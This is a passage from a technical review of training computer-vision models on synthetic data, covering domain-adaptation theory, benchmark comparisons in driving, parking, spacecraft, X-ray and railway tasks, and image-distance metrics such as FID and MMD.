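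A smaller distance between the source and target distributions also doesn't guarantee that the source covers more of the target. Johansson and colleagues constructed two pairs of domains, one in which the source covered the whole target and one in which it missed a good part of it. The maximum mean discrepancy, a popular distance, was smaller for the second pair. They proposed measuring missing support instead, and their measure was 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

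For neural networks, the bounds have so far had little practical value. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous, meaning too high to rule out any error rate. Much of the looseness came from terms that account for the finite sample size. Newer statistical tools tightened the bounds considerably, but the tightest ones that developers could estimate used importance weighting, which again assumes overlap.

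### Why no algorithm can avoid these assumptions

The bound applies to any model, however it was trained. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in the worst case, even a well-designed algorithm that uses unlabelled real data cannot do better.

Their simplest example places all inputs on a line at multiples of a small spacing $\xi$. Synthetic inputs sit at the odd multiples and have label 0, while real inputs sit at the even multiples and have label 1. The models are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. No input occurs in both domains, so none has conflicting labels and covariate shift holds. The points alternate along the line, so the divergence is only $\xi$. Yet a threshold that classifies the synthetic points correctly misclassifies nearly all the real ones, and $\lambda$ is $1-\xi$.

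The general theorem uses two labelling rules that agree on every synthetic input and disagree on every real one. An algorithm receives the same data under either rule, so it returns the same model. That model's error rates on real data under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the algorithm is randomised, or its output depends on which sample it draws, the error under at least one rule reaches 50% with probability at least one half. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, even when covariate shift holds and the divergence is arbitrarily small. A companion theorem gives the same result when $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is not. A developer therefore needs both $\lambda$ and the divergence to be small, even when covariate shift holds.

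Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also found that importance weighting can greatly increase error. Suppose synthetic inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while real inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Unweighted training of a threshold classifier puts the threshold at 0.7 and gives every real input the label 0. Weighted training uses only the synthetic examples above 0.9 and gives every real input the label 1. If the real labels are 1, weighting cuts the error from 100% to 0. If they are 0, it raises the error from 0 to 100%. The labelled synthetic data and the unlabelled real data are identical in the two cases, which differ only in that the second has concept shift.

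These examples hold even without missing support. According to the paper, giving every missing input a tiny probability does not change them, because a sample of realistic size would still not contain those inputs. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Much of that data can be unlabelled real data, which is cheaper to collect than labelled data.

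### Covered, partly covered and uncovered

The most direct theory of synthetic training comes from Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* They assume covariate shift, so their guarantees don't extend to conflicting labelling rules. The real input distribution then splits into two parts,

$$P_T=P_T^{a}+P_T^{s}$$

where $P_T^{a}$ is the part that the synthetic distribution covers and $P_T^{s}$ lies on a set of inputs to which it gives zero probability. What a developer can guarantee depends on which of the two parts is empty.

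**If the synthetic data covers everything,** training transfers. Some errors are unavoidable because some images are ambiguous, so the theorem limits the excess error, the amount by which the model's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Let $\hat h_n$ be the model trained on $n$ synthetic examples, $R_T^*$ the lowest possible real error, and $M$ the largest value of the density ratio. With high probability, and leaving out constants,

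$$R_T(\hat h_n)-R_T^*\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{M\,(\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}+r_n)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the gap between the true label probabilities and the closest the network can come to them on synthetic data. The term $r_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Apart from the factor $M$, the same formula holds for training on real data. The factor appears because the average of a non-negative quantity over real inputs is at most $M$ times its average over synthetic inputs. If no input is more than 30 times as likely in reality as in simulation, the bound on the excess error is $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, times as large as it would be without the shift.

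If the ratio has no maximum but the average of its square is finite, the model still improves with more data, but more slowly. Ignoring $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples when the ratio has a maximum and 256 times as many when only the average of its square is finite.

**If the synthetic data covers only part of reality,** the guarantee fails for the rest. A classifier could give the best answer on covered inputs and the worst answer on uncovered ones. Odunlami and colleagues proved that any class of models flexible enough to imitate this classifier to within $\varepsilon$ contains a model whose synthetic error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible and whose error on the uncovered part is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst possible. Even infinite synthetic data would not expose this bad model, because it differs from a good one only on inputs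 that the synthetic distribution never produces. The theorem does not show that training will find the bad model. That depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm.

**If the synthetic data covers none of the real inputs,** the same construction applies to all of them. Where perfect classification is possible, a flexible enough model class contains a model with almost no error on synthetic data and an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% on real data.

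Mathematically, coverage can easily fail completely, even for photorealistic images. An infinitely thin sheet of paper in a room has zero volume, so a point chosen at random in the room almost never lies on it. Some older image generators turn a short list of random numbers into a picture with far more pixel values, so their outputs probably form a similarly thin set in the space of all images. Odunlami and colleagues consider this less clear for diffusion models, which may give positive density to the whole space. Adding random noise to every pixel of a simulator's images would also give the whole space positive density. This formal coverage is nearly useless, though, because the density ratio for an image of a real cable trough would be finite but extremely large. Developers can also hardly verify full coverage for realistic images.

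### Wasserstein distance and smooth models

It seems natural that a model should transfer if every real image closely resembles some synthetic one. The Wasserstein distance makes this idea precise. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move synthetic inputs to turn their distribution into the real one:

$$W_1(P_S,P_T)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|\big]$$

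The infimum runs over all ways $\pi$ of pairing synthetic inputs $x$ with real inputs $x'$.

A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee transfer for an unrestricted model. In the example with odd and even points, moving each synthetic point by one step turns it into a real one, so the distance is $\xi$, which can be arbitrarily small. A sufficiently flexible model can still be right about every odd point and wrong about every even one. The same could happen with images if a faint pattern of sensor noise appears only in real recordings. The pattern barely changes the distance between images, but a model could answer correctly only when it is absent.

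A Lipschitz condition rules out such switches. It limits how fast a function can change: $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(x)-f(x')|\leq L\|x-x'\|$ for all pairs of inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for an image, which is positive when it reports an obstacle. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of an obstacle, which is positive when an obstacle is more likely than not. Odunlami and colleagues require both functions to be Lipschitz, with constants $L_f$ and $L^*$, and the true label never to be completely certain. Then around each synthetic image $x$ that the model classifies correctly there is a safe radius

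$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

within which neither function can change sign. Any real image closer than that has the same best answer as $x$, and the model gives it. The excess real error is therefore at most the probability that a real image lies outside all of these safe regions. If the model's score is 2 with $L_f=4$, and the true log-odds are 3 with $L^*=10$, the radius is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3. This guarantee can hold even when the synthetic data covers nothing, since the real inputs only have to be close to synthetic ones.

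A related theorem in the same paper does use the Wasserstein distance:

$$R_T(\hat h_n)-R_T^*\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}+r_n+L\,W_1(P_S,P_T)}$$

where $L$ combines the smoothness of the model with that of the true label probabilities. Other bounds of this kind, such as the one in *Beyond Real Data* (2025) for training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, also assume smooth models. There is a cost to smoothness, because a model that can change only slowly may be unable to fit the labels. As $L$ falls, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ rises, so making the model ever smoother can eventually worsen the bound.

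For an obstacle detector, the more serious difficulty is $L^*$, which is a property of the railway and not of the model. A person far down the track may take up a few dozen pixels out of millions. Replacing those pixels with background moves the image only a short distance but changes the correct answer. The true log-odds must therefore change steeply, which makes $L^*$ large and the safe radius tiny. The guarantee would be more useful with a measure of distance that puts images with and without a person far apart, but finding one nearly amounts to solving the detection problem.

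### What happened in experiments

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. When a disc of synthetic points covered a ring of real ones, networks trained on the synthetic points improved at about the same rate as networks trained on the real ones. With small training sets, results from synthetic training varied much more, because few synthetic points fell within the ring. The researchers therefore recommend using many more examples when training on synthetic data than when training on real data.

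The team then started from identical distributions and gradually moved the synthetic disc away. Moving it across the boundary between the classes removed one class from the training data, and the error on real data rose almost in a single step to that of random guessing. Near that step, some training runs still reached the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. Moving the disc along the boundary kept both classes in the data, and the typical network's error stayed well below that of random guessing even after the discs no longer overlapped, though runs still varied widely. Whether missing support causes failure therefore depends on where the missing inputs lie relative to the boundary.

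A more realistic test used 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four image generators: FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three produced one image per photograph and HunyuanImage produced 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200.

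A domain classifier separated real from synthetic images almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic images looked photorealistic. Two distributions have no overlap exactly when a perfect separator exists, so this suggests, but does not prove, that the synthetic images miss most of the real distribution's support. The classifier's accuracy was slightly below 100%, and overlapping distributions can be almost perfectly separable if their density ratios are extreme. The classifier may also have relied on traces of image processing that have nothing to do with cats or bears.

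To find out whether the bad model from the theorem exists in practice, the team trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images but reached 99.25% on real ones, so testing it only on synthetic data would not have revealed the failure. If the two kinds of image had overlapped substantially, their labels would have conflicted and no network could have fit both.

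The result was very different when the team trained 90 architectures from 14 families in the ordinary way, on correctly labeled synthetic images alone. For every generator, architectures with higher error on synthetic test images also tended to have higher error on real ones. The squared correlation $r^2$, the share of the variation in real error that a straight-line fit to synthetic error accounts for, was as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

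The model with 99.25% error on real images is the worst case, and Odunlami and colleagues write that it would almost certainly never arise in normal training. They attribute the usual correlation to the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning their tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Why those biases favour rules that also work on real images is an open question. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes a similar pattern, known as accuracy on the line, for many other distribution shifts in computer vision.

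The correlation is good evidence that synthetic tests can help rank models, but it doesn't give a model's real error. If the real error were always three times the synthetic error plus 5 points, $r^2$ would be 1, and a model with 1% synthetic error would have 8% real error. Estimating this relationship requires labelled real images. The experiment also posed an easier problem than most simulators do, because the captions gave the synthetic images much the same content as the photographs. It tested the appearance gap but included no equivalent of the cable trough.

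### A worked example

Suppose the simulator covers 97% of the inputs that the obstacle detector meets on the real line, and the detector is wrong on 1% of those. The other 3% of real inputs are uncovered. If $e$ is the unknown error rate on the uncovered inputs, then

$$R_T=0.97\times 0.01+0.03\,e$$

| Error on uncovered inputs | Overall real error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97% |
| 10% | 1.27% |
| 50% | 2.47% |
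| 100% | 3.97% |

All four rows are compatible with the same synthetic test results, so the real error is between 0.97% and 3.97%, and no synthetic test from this simulator can narrow that range. Further training might reduce the error on covered inputs to zero, but the range would still be three percentage points wide, from 0% to 3%.

This is a simple case of partial identification, in which the data can narrow a quantity to an interval but not to a single value. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) apply partial identification to records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. They estimate performance from the data where the two rules overlap and bound it elsewhere, first by assuming only that outcomes have a minimum and maximum, and then more tightly with a Lipschitz condition. They recommend varying the Lipschitz constant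 to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

A developer could treat the detector the same way. If a smoothness argument guaranteed correct answers for two-thirds of the uncovered inputs, the upper limit would fall from 3.97% to 1.97%. Without such an argument, the developer has to test the detector on labelled real images of uncovered scenes, or extend the simulator to include those scenes.

The 97% figure also has to come from a source other than the synthetic data, which contains no examples of the real inputs the simulator misses. The figure matters because the width of the error range equals the uncovered share. If the simulator covered only 90% of real inputs, with the same 1% error on those, the real error could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

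## How much performance is lost on real data

The loss from training on synthetic data can mean two things. Let $h_{syn}$ be a model trained on synthetic data, $h_{real}$ the same kind of model trained on real data, and $A_S$ and $A_T$ a model's scores on synthetic and real test data. Then

$$\text{performance gap}=A_S(h_{syn})-A_T(h_{syn}),\qquad \text{shortfall}=A_T(h_{real})-A_T(h_{syn})$$

The performance gap depends partly on how hard the two test sets are. Suppose a model trained on synthetic images scores 90 on synthetic test images and 70 on real ones. If the same network scores 75 on the real images after training on real data, synthetic training accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point gap, and the harder test accounts for the rest. Most published comparisons report the difference between the two scores on real images, which is also more useful to a developer choosing training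 data.

### Street scenes

Most of the evidence comes from driving. GTA5 is a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Researchers use it to train a network to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person, and test the network on 500 real images from Cityscapes. For comparison, they train the same network on the 2,975 real images in the Cityscapes training set.

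Early models trained on synthetic images performed poorly on real ones. In *CyCADA* (2017), a network trained only on images from the video game GTA5 had an mIoU of 21.7 out of 100, compared with 67.4 when it was trained on real images from Cityscapes. For riders (people on bicycles or motorcycles), the IoU was 0.9 with the game images and 55.2 with the real ones. Adapting the models with unlabelled real images helped, but *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) still reported shortfalls of 22.7 to 37.5 points for adapted models.

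Developers usually start with a network already trained on other images, and better starting networks account for much of the progress since then. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares methods that train on synthetic street scenes and use no images from the target domain, averaging their scores over three real driving datasets. The best score was 48.0 for methods that started from ResNet-101, an older network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. It was 57.8 with the newer MiT-B5 and 68.3 with a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge image collection. These networks were trained on real photographs before any synthetic images, so "synthetic-only" describes just the labelled training data.

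*VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) provides the best-matched comparison. The researchers trained one architecture, built on the foundation model DINOv2, on four training sets and tested it on Cityscapes each time.

| Labelled training data | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 |
| GTA5, Synthia and Synscapes (59,367 synthetic images) | 75.9 |
| Real driving sets other than Cityscapes | 83.0 |
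| Cityscapes | 85.0 |

The shortfall is 13.2 points for GTA5 and 9.1 for the three synthetic sets together. Part of it arises because the model trained on Cityscapes is tested on images from the same project, with the same cameras and labelling rules. The model in the third row, trained on other real sets, lacks this advantage and scores 2 points lower. That leaves about 7 of the 9.1 points for the difference between synthetic and real training data. This split is rough, because the other real sets also cover more varied conditions than Cityscapes does.

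Missing labels may account for part of the 2 points. Englert and Dubbelman show examples in which an adapted version of their model correctly marked a person, a pole and a traffic sign that the Cityscapes annotators had missed. The test counts these correct predictions as errors.

A fairer test uses real images from a data set that neither model trained on. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) reports results on BDD100K and Mapillary, two varied sets of real street images. The model scored 62.5 on BDD100K and 72.0 on Mapillary after training on GTA5, compared with 67.6 and 78.5 after training on Cityscapes. Training on GTA5 therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points on BDD100K and 6.5 on Mapillary.

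The gap shrinks further with more varied synthetic data. *Rein++* (2025) combines GTA5 with Synthia and UrbanSyn, two sets of rendered city scenes, totaling 41,905 images. The method leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains a small add-on module and the output layers. With the largest version of DINOv2, synthetic training gave 63.7 on BDD100K and 74.7 on Mapillary, while training on Cityscapes gave 64.6 and 75.8. Across the six pretrained networks in the paper, synthetic training scored 0.9 to 4.1 points lower than Cityscapes training on BDD100K and 1.1 to 2.7 points lower on Mapillary.

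The synthetic sets had an advantage in these comparisons because they were 8 to 14 times as large as the Cityscapes training set, and because Cityscapes, unlike BDD100K, has no night images. This makes the comparisons unfair as a test of whether one synthetic image is worth one real image. They are more reasonable for deciding how to spend a fixed budget, since simulators are meant to produce many labelled images cheaply.

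Performance on real data also depends heavily on the choice of synthetic set. In *MC-PanDA++* (2026), replacing Synthia with the more realistic UrbanSyn raised panoptic quality on Cityscapes by 11.3 points for a model adapted to unlabelled real images. Panoptic quality requires the model to separate individual objects as well as label each pixel.

However, realism alone is a poor guide to how well a model trained on synthetic data will perform on real data. In another experiment with a different set-up, Englert and Dubbelman trained one model on Synscapes and another on GTA5. The two models scored almost the same on Cityscapes, 59.7 and 59.2. But on WildDash2, a real set with more varied places, lighting and cameras, the Synscapes model scored 45.5 and the GTA5 model 53.7. Synscapes imitates Cityscapes, and a developer who tested only on Cityscapes would have missed how much worse the Synscapes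 model performs on other streets.

### Parking slots

In one recent driving study, training on synthetic data seems to work better than training on real data. Zhang, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Enhancing AVM-based parking-slot detection with synthetic data*, report that models trained only on synthetic images had precision up to 1.32 percentage points higher than models trained only on real ones. The 1.32-point difference comes from a detector called DeepPS.

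The detector, DeepPS, looks for painted parking slots in a top-down view stitched together from several cameras on the car. To make synthetic images, the team erased the markings from real images and painted new slots on the empty ground, with random shapes, colours and textures. Precision is the share of reported slots that are correct, and recall is the share of actual slots that the detector finds. On 1,274 real test images, DeepPS scored as follows.

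| Training data | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,550 | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| All synthetic | about 300,000 | 42.6% | 52.6% |
| Selected synthetic | 24,000 | 94.9% | 66.6% |

Training on synthetic instead of real images raised precision slightly but lowered recall by 22 points. The detector trained on synthetic images missed a third of the parking slots, while the one trained on real images missed 11%. The pattern held for two other detectors and on a second data set, where DeepPS gained 1.1 points of precision and lost 11.9 points of recall. Zhang and colleagues report the gain in precision in their abstract but not the loss in recall. The loss may be tolerable for parking, since a driver only loses a space when the detector misses a slot. For an obstacle detector on a train, the same changes would mean fewer false alarms but many more missed people.

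The selected images also depend heavily on real data. Their backgrounds are real, and Zhang and colleagues selected the images using a model trained on labelled real images. They ran the model on every synthetic image and kept the 24,000 for which its predictions were closest to the correct slot positions. This probably removed many unusual slots along with the unrealistic ones, which could explain why the new detector finds fewer slots. The test set may also have influenced the selection. The team chose 24,000 after comparing five set sizes, and their scores for that size are identical to one detector's final test scores.

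Another of their experiments shows why slots were missed. They replaced the random slot shapes with the layouts from the original photographs and kept the other random variations. For a detector based on a graph network, recall rose from 66.3% to 94.7% and precision from 96.4% to 99.5%. Training on the real images had given 92.6% recall and 95.9% precision. In Prabhu and colleagues' terms, the problem was mainly a content gap, because the painted slots looked real enough but had the wrong shapes and arrangements. The fix required labelled real layouts, so it is closer to data augmentation, in which developers train on altered copies of real images, than to training without real data.

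### Spacecraft

A spacecraft that services or docks with another needs to know the other's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. Collecting thousands of labelled photographs in orbit is impractical, so the main benchmark, SPEED+, provides synthetic images for training and laboratory images for testing. The training and validation images are 59,960 renderings of a satellite called Tango, according to *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022). The test images show a physical model of Tango in a laboratory at Stanford University. In 6,740 of them, soft light imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth, and in the other 2,791 a lamp imitates direct sunlight.

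*Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) explains that the test images differ from the renderings mainly in lighting and spacecraft texture. Direct sunlight is the harder test, according to the paper, because it overexposes the images.

In a 2021 competition on SPEED+, the organisers kept the labels of the test images secret. A team's score was the sum of its average position error (as a fraction of the distance to the target) and its average orientation error (in radians). *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) lists a position error of 0.0483 and an orientation error of 0.1163 in soft light for lava1302, the team that won the direct-sunlight category. The position error is roughly 48 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, and the orientation error is roughly 6.7 degrees.

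Such results are not a reliable measure of synthetic-only training. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) notes that leading teams heavily altered their training images to resemble the test images, in some cases using prior knowledge of the hidden test conditions. Several teams also reconstructed the unreleased 3D model of Tango and rendered large training sets. The 2022 paper describes a competition entry that also trained on the unlabelled test images, with a separate model for each kind of lighting.

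*FastPose-ViT* uses only the released data and generic image alterations. It matched the best methods on SPEED, an older benchmark whose training and test images come from the same domain, but fell behind on SPEED+. The other teams had advantages it lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence of which network is better, but it suggests that strong results on SPEED+ have depended on knowing the target domain.

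The competition also had no reference model trained on labelled laboratory images, so the performance lost by training on synthetic images cannot be calculated from its results. *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) includes such a model and reports that methods that do well on synthetic images do much worse on real or laboratory images, although a little labelled laboratory data helps greatly. Even a perfect result on SPEED+ would not show how well a model performs on images taken in orbit.

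### Runways, X-rays and railways

Aviation has a similar benchmark for detecting runways during landing. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) combines airport approaches rendered with Google Earth and real frames from landing videos for testing. Developers can use it to measure how far a detector's score falls between rendered and real runways. The original set has no matching collection of real training images, so developers cannot use it to measure how much worse a detector performs when trained on rendered images instead of real ones.

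Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023) made a much better controlled comparison in medicine. *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms for X-ray image analysis* describes their approach, SyntheX, which simulates X-rays from CT scans (3D images of the body). For the hip, they worked out the camera position behind each real X-ray and simulated the same view of the same anatomy. Models trained on realistic simulations, with strong random variation in the images, performed about as well on real X-rays as models trained on the matched real set, and could do better when the simulated set was larger.

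Each simulated image had a real counterpart, so the two sets matched in size and content, and the comparison was a fair test of appearance. A developer without real X-rays to copy would also face a gap in content, and could get much worse results if the simulator produced the wrong mix of patients or left out surgical tools.

In their railway study, Alexandrescu and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size and similar content, although their generator had been trained on real railway images.

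### What the small shortfalls have in common

The table lists the comparisons that have a score for both kinds of training. All scores come from tests on real images and use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and measure | Synthetic training data | Real training data | Real test data | Synthetic-trained | Real-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, mIoU (*CyCADA*) | GTA5 | Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 21.7 | 67.4 |
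| Street scenes, mIoU (Englert and Dubbelman) | Three sets | Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Street scenes, mIoU (Bai and colleagues) | GTA5 | Cityscapes | Mapillary | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Street scenes, mIoU (*Rein++*) | Three sets | Cityscapes | Mapillary | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| Parking slots, recall (Zhang and colleagues) | 24,000 selected images | 2,550 images | 1,274 images | 66.6 | 88.7 |
| Railway track, mIoU (Alexandrescu and colleagues) | 3,000 generated images | 3,000 images | 500 images | 78.3 | 78.5 |

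Realistic content seems to matter most. The generated railway images and the simulated hip X-rays both followed real scenes closely, and models trained on them lost little performance. The parking study is stronger evidence because it changed only the slot layouts, not how they were drawn, and recall rose by 28 points. Realistic street scenes are harder to produce because whole cities have to be created from scratch. *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes the remaining gap between realistic renderings and Cityscapes to differences in architecture, vegetation, the appearance of objects and the camera. More detailed 3D models could reduce these differences, but they are so expensive that synthetic data would no longer be a cheap source of labelled data.

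Large pretrained networks also help, perhaps because they have already learned what real objects look like and have less to learn from the synthetic images. *Rein++* reports some evidence for this. After training on GTA5, a DINOv2 network scored 65.7 on Cityscapes with all of its 304 million parameters retrained, 68.1 with the network left unchanged and only the output layers trained, and 70.7 with the small add-on module. Full retraining fitted the game images best but gave the worst result on real ones, apparently because the extra flexibility let the network learn more of the game's peculiarities.

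There is less evidence on sensor physics. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, simulated lens and exposure effects in synthetic street images and tuned them to resemble a real camera's. This raised a segmentation model's cross-domain performance by over 7%. X-ray imaging may be a favourable case for synthetic data because the image depends mainly on how much radiation the body absorbs, which a CT scan helps to predict, while a street photograph depends on reflections from thousands of different surfaces.

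Constraining the scene does not by itself ensure a small gap between synthetic and real performance. SPEED+ contains only a single known satellite, yet its lighting and surface texture cause serious problems. The X-ray task was also constrained, but its simulation reproduced the physics of the image well. None of these studies varied content, pretraining and sensor realism together, so their relative importance remains uncertain, and it probably differs between tasks.

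### Rare and dangerous cases

Average scores can hide failures on rare classes. In *CyCADA*, an adapted version of one network labelled 83.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 93.1% for the same network trained on real images from Cityscapes. But the adapted version's IoU for bicycles was 0, compared with 65.1 for the version trained on real images.

Mean IoU can also hide a bad result in one class. *Rein++* compares retraining all of a DINOv2 network with leaving it unchanged. The unchanged network had a higher mean IoU over the 19 classes (68.0 against 65.0), but its IoU for trains was much lower (35.0 against 61.3).

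Classes of vulnerable people tend to score low. The final *Rein++* model in that experiment had an IoU of 94.0 for cars, 81.1 for pedestrians and 52.5 for riders. Synthetic training explains only part of the gap, since the network *CyCADA* trained on real images had 92.2 for cars and 55.2 for riders. Some of the errors may also be harmless. Labeling a cyclist as a pedestrian lowers the IoU for both classes, but a car would brake for either.

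Even the score for a single class can mislead, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose the test images show one person close to the camera, who covers 20,000 pixels, and 20 people far away, who cover 100 pixels each. A model that marks the nearby person perfectly and misses everyone else has an IoU of

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+20\times 100}\approx 0.91$$

The detector missed 20 of 21 distant people. A train at high speed takes hundreds of metres to stop, so it needs to detect people that far away. Hagn found that occlusion, contrast with the background and distance strongly affect whether a detector finds a pedestrian, so a safety test should report the miss rate separately for each factor.

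Average pose errors are just as ambiguous. An average orientation error of 6.7 degrees could mean that every estimate is off by about that much, which a docking system might tolerate. It could also mean that 96.3% of the estimates are perfect and 3.7% are off by 180 degrees, which puts the satellite facing the opposite way.

Averages over conditions hide differences that can be larger than the shortfall from synthetic training. Even a model trained on real images can perform poorly in conditions those images leave out. Bai and colleagues' model, trained on real Cityscapes images, scored 83.7 in fog and 57.9 at night on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad conditions. That difference of about 26 points is nearly three times the 9.1-point shortfall that Englert and Dubbelman measured on Cityscapes.

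Very rare conditions may not appear in a test set. If one real image in 1,000 shows a train leaving a tunnel into low sun, a random test set of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing no such image.

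## How the gap is measured for a given model

Comparing a model's scores on synthetic and real images requires labelled real images, and the cause of any difference can't be determined from the scores. Developers therefore also measure the data sets and the model's response to them. Most of these measurements need no labels, although some need a real and a synthetic image of the same scene. The simplest compare only the images. Others record what happens inside the model, or try to find which parts of an image determined its answer.

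### Distances between data sets

Researchers pass each image through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features, and then compare the features of the synthetic and real data sets. Comparing pixel values works poorly because two photographs of the same track taken a metre apart differ in almost every pixel.

The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains, a network called Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet photographs, produces 2,048 features per image. The developer fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions) to each data set and computes the distance between the two:

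$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_T-\mu_S\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_T+\Sigma_S-2(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ are the average features of the real and synthetic images, $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the covariance matrices of those features, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2+(\sigma_T-\sigma_S)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on real images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 on synthetic ones, the distance is $1^2+1^2=2$.

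Two data sets can differ and still have a Fréchet distance of 0. Suppose the feature is $-1$ for half the real images and $1$ for the other half. For synthetic images it is $0$ in three-quarters of cases, $-2$ in an eighth and $2$ in an eighth. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance is 0, even though they share no values.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not assume a Gaussian. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are:

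$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random real images and $y$ and $y'$ are random synthetic ones. With the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the average similarity in the example is 0.57 between real images, 0.64 between synthetic images and 0.53 between a real and a synthetic one. The squared discrepancy is $0.57+0.64-2\times0.53=0.15$, so this measure detects the difference that the Fréchet distance missed. Not every kernel would. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a popular version of MMD, uses a cubic kernel that compares only averages of the features' first, second and third powers. These are equal in the example, so KID would also be 0.

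FID is also unreliable for small data sets. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate them accurately. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) therefore uses an unbiased estimate of squared MMD, calculated on 500 random subsets of 50 images each.

The choice of feature network matters as much as the formula. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that, in radiology, networks trained on everyday photographs are poorly suited to assessing fine anatomical detail. *CLUE* (2025), which generates endoscopic images of the eardrum, first fine-tunes Inception-V3 on medical images. A railway developer would have a similar problem if the features barely changed when a person appeared on a distant track.

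### Whether a smaller distance means better training data

*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested 16 distances on 20 sets of aerial video frames. The main comparison uses six of these sets. Five have a balanced mix of content, with two taken from the same footage as the reference images and three from elsewhere. The sixth came from the same footage as the reference images but was narrowed to a single dominant class, video sequence or range of object sizes. The table gives average ranks among all 20 sets, where 1 is closest to the reference.

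| Distance | Same footage, balanced | Other footage, balanced | Same footage, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.75 | 12.50 | 6.50 |
| KID | 2.50 | 10.75 | 6.75 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 5.50 | 5.25 | 13.25 |

FID and KID ranked the narrowed set well ahead of the balanced footage from elsewhere. MMD ranked the narrowed set last but barely distinguished between the two balanced kinds. By analogy, a developer who chose a railway simulator by its FID might pick one with realistic ballast but almost no people. The test relies on the assumption that a balanced set from elsewhere makes better training data than a narrowed set from the right place. This is plausible but would depend on how different the footage looks.

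Distances track detector scores more closely when the image sets have the same content. Nam and colleagues also generated 18 sets of images from the same real layouts, trained a detector on each, and compared the detectors' scores with the distances. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.91 for FID on everyday photographs and 0.89 on drone images. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the correlation depended on the feature network. CLIP features gave 0.92 on the photographs and 0.85 on the drone images, while DINOv2 features gave 0.56 and 0.95.

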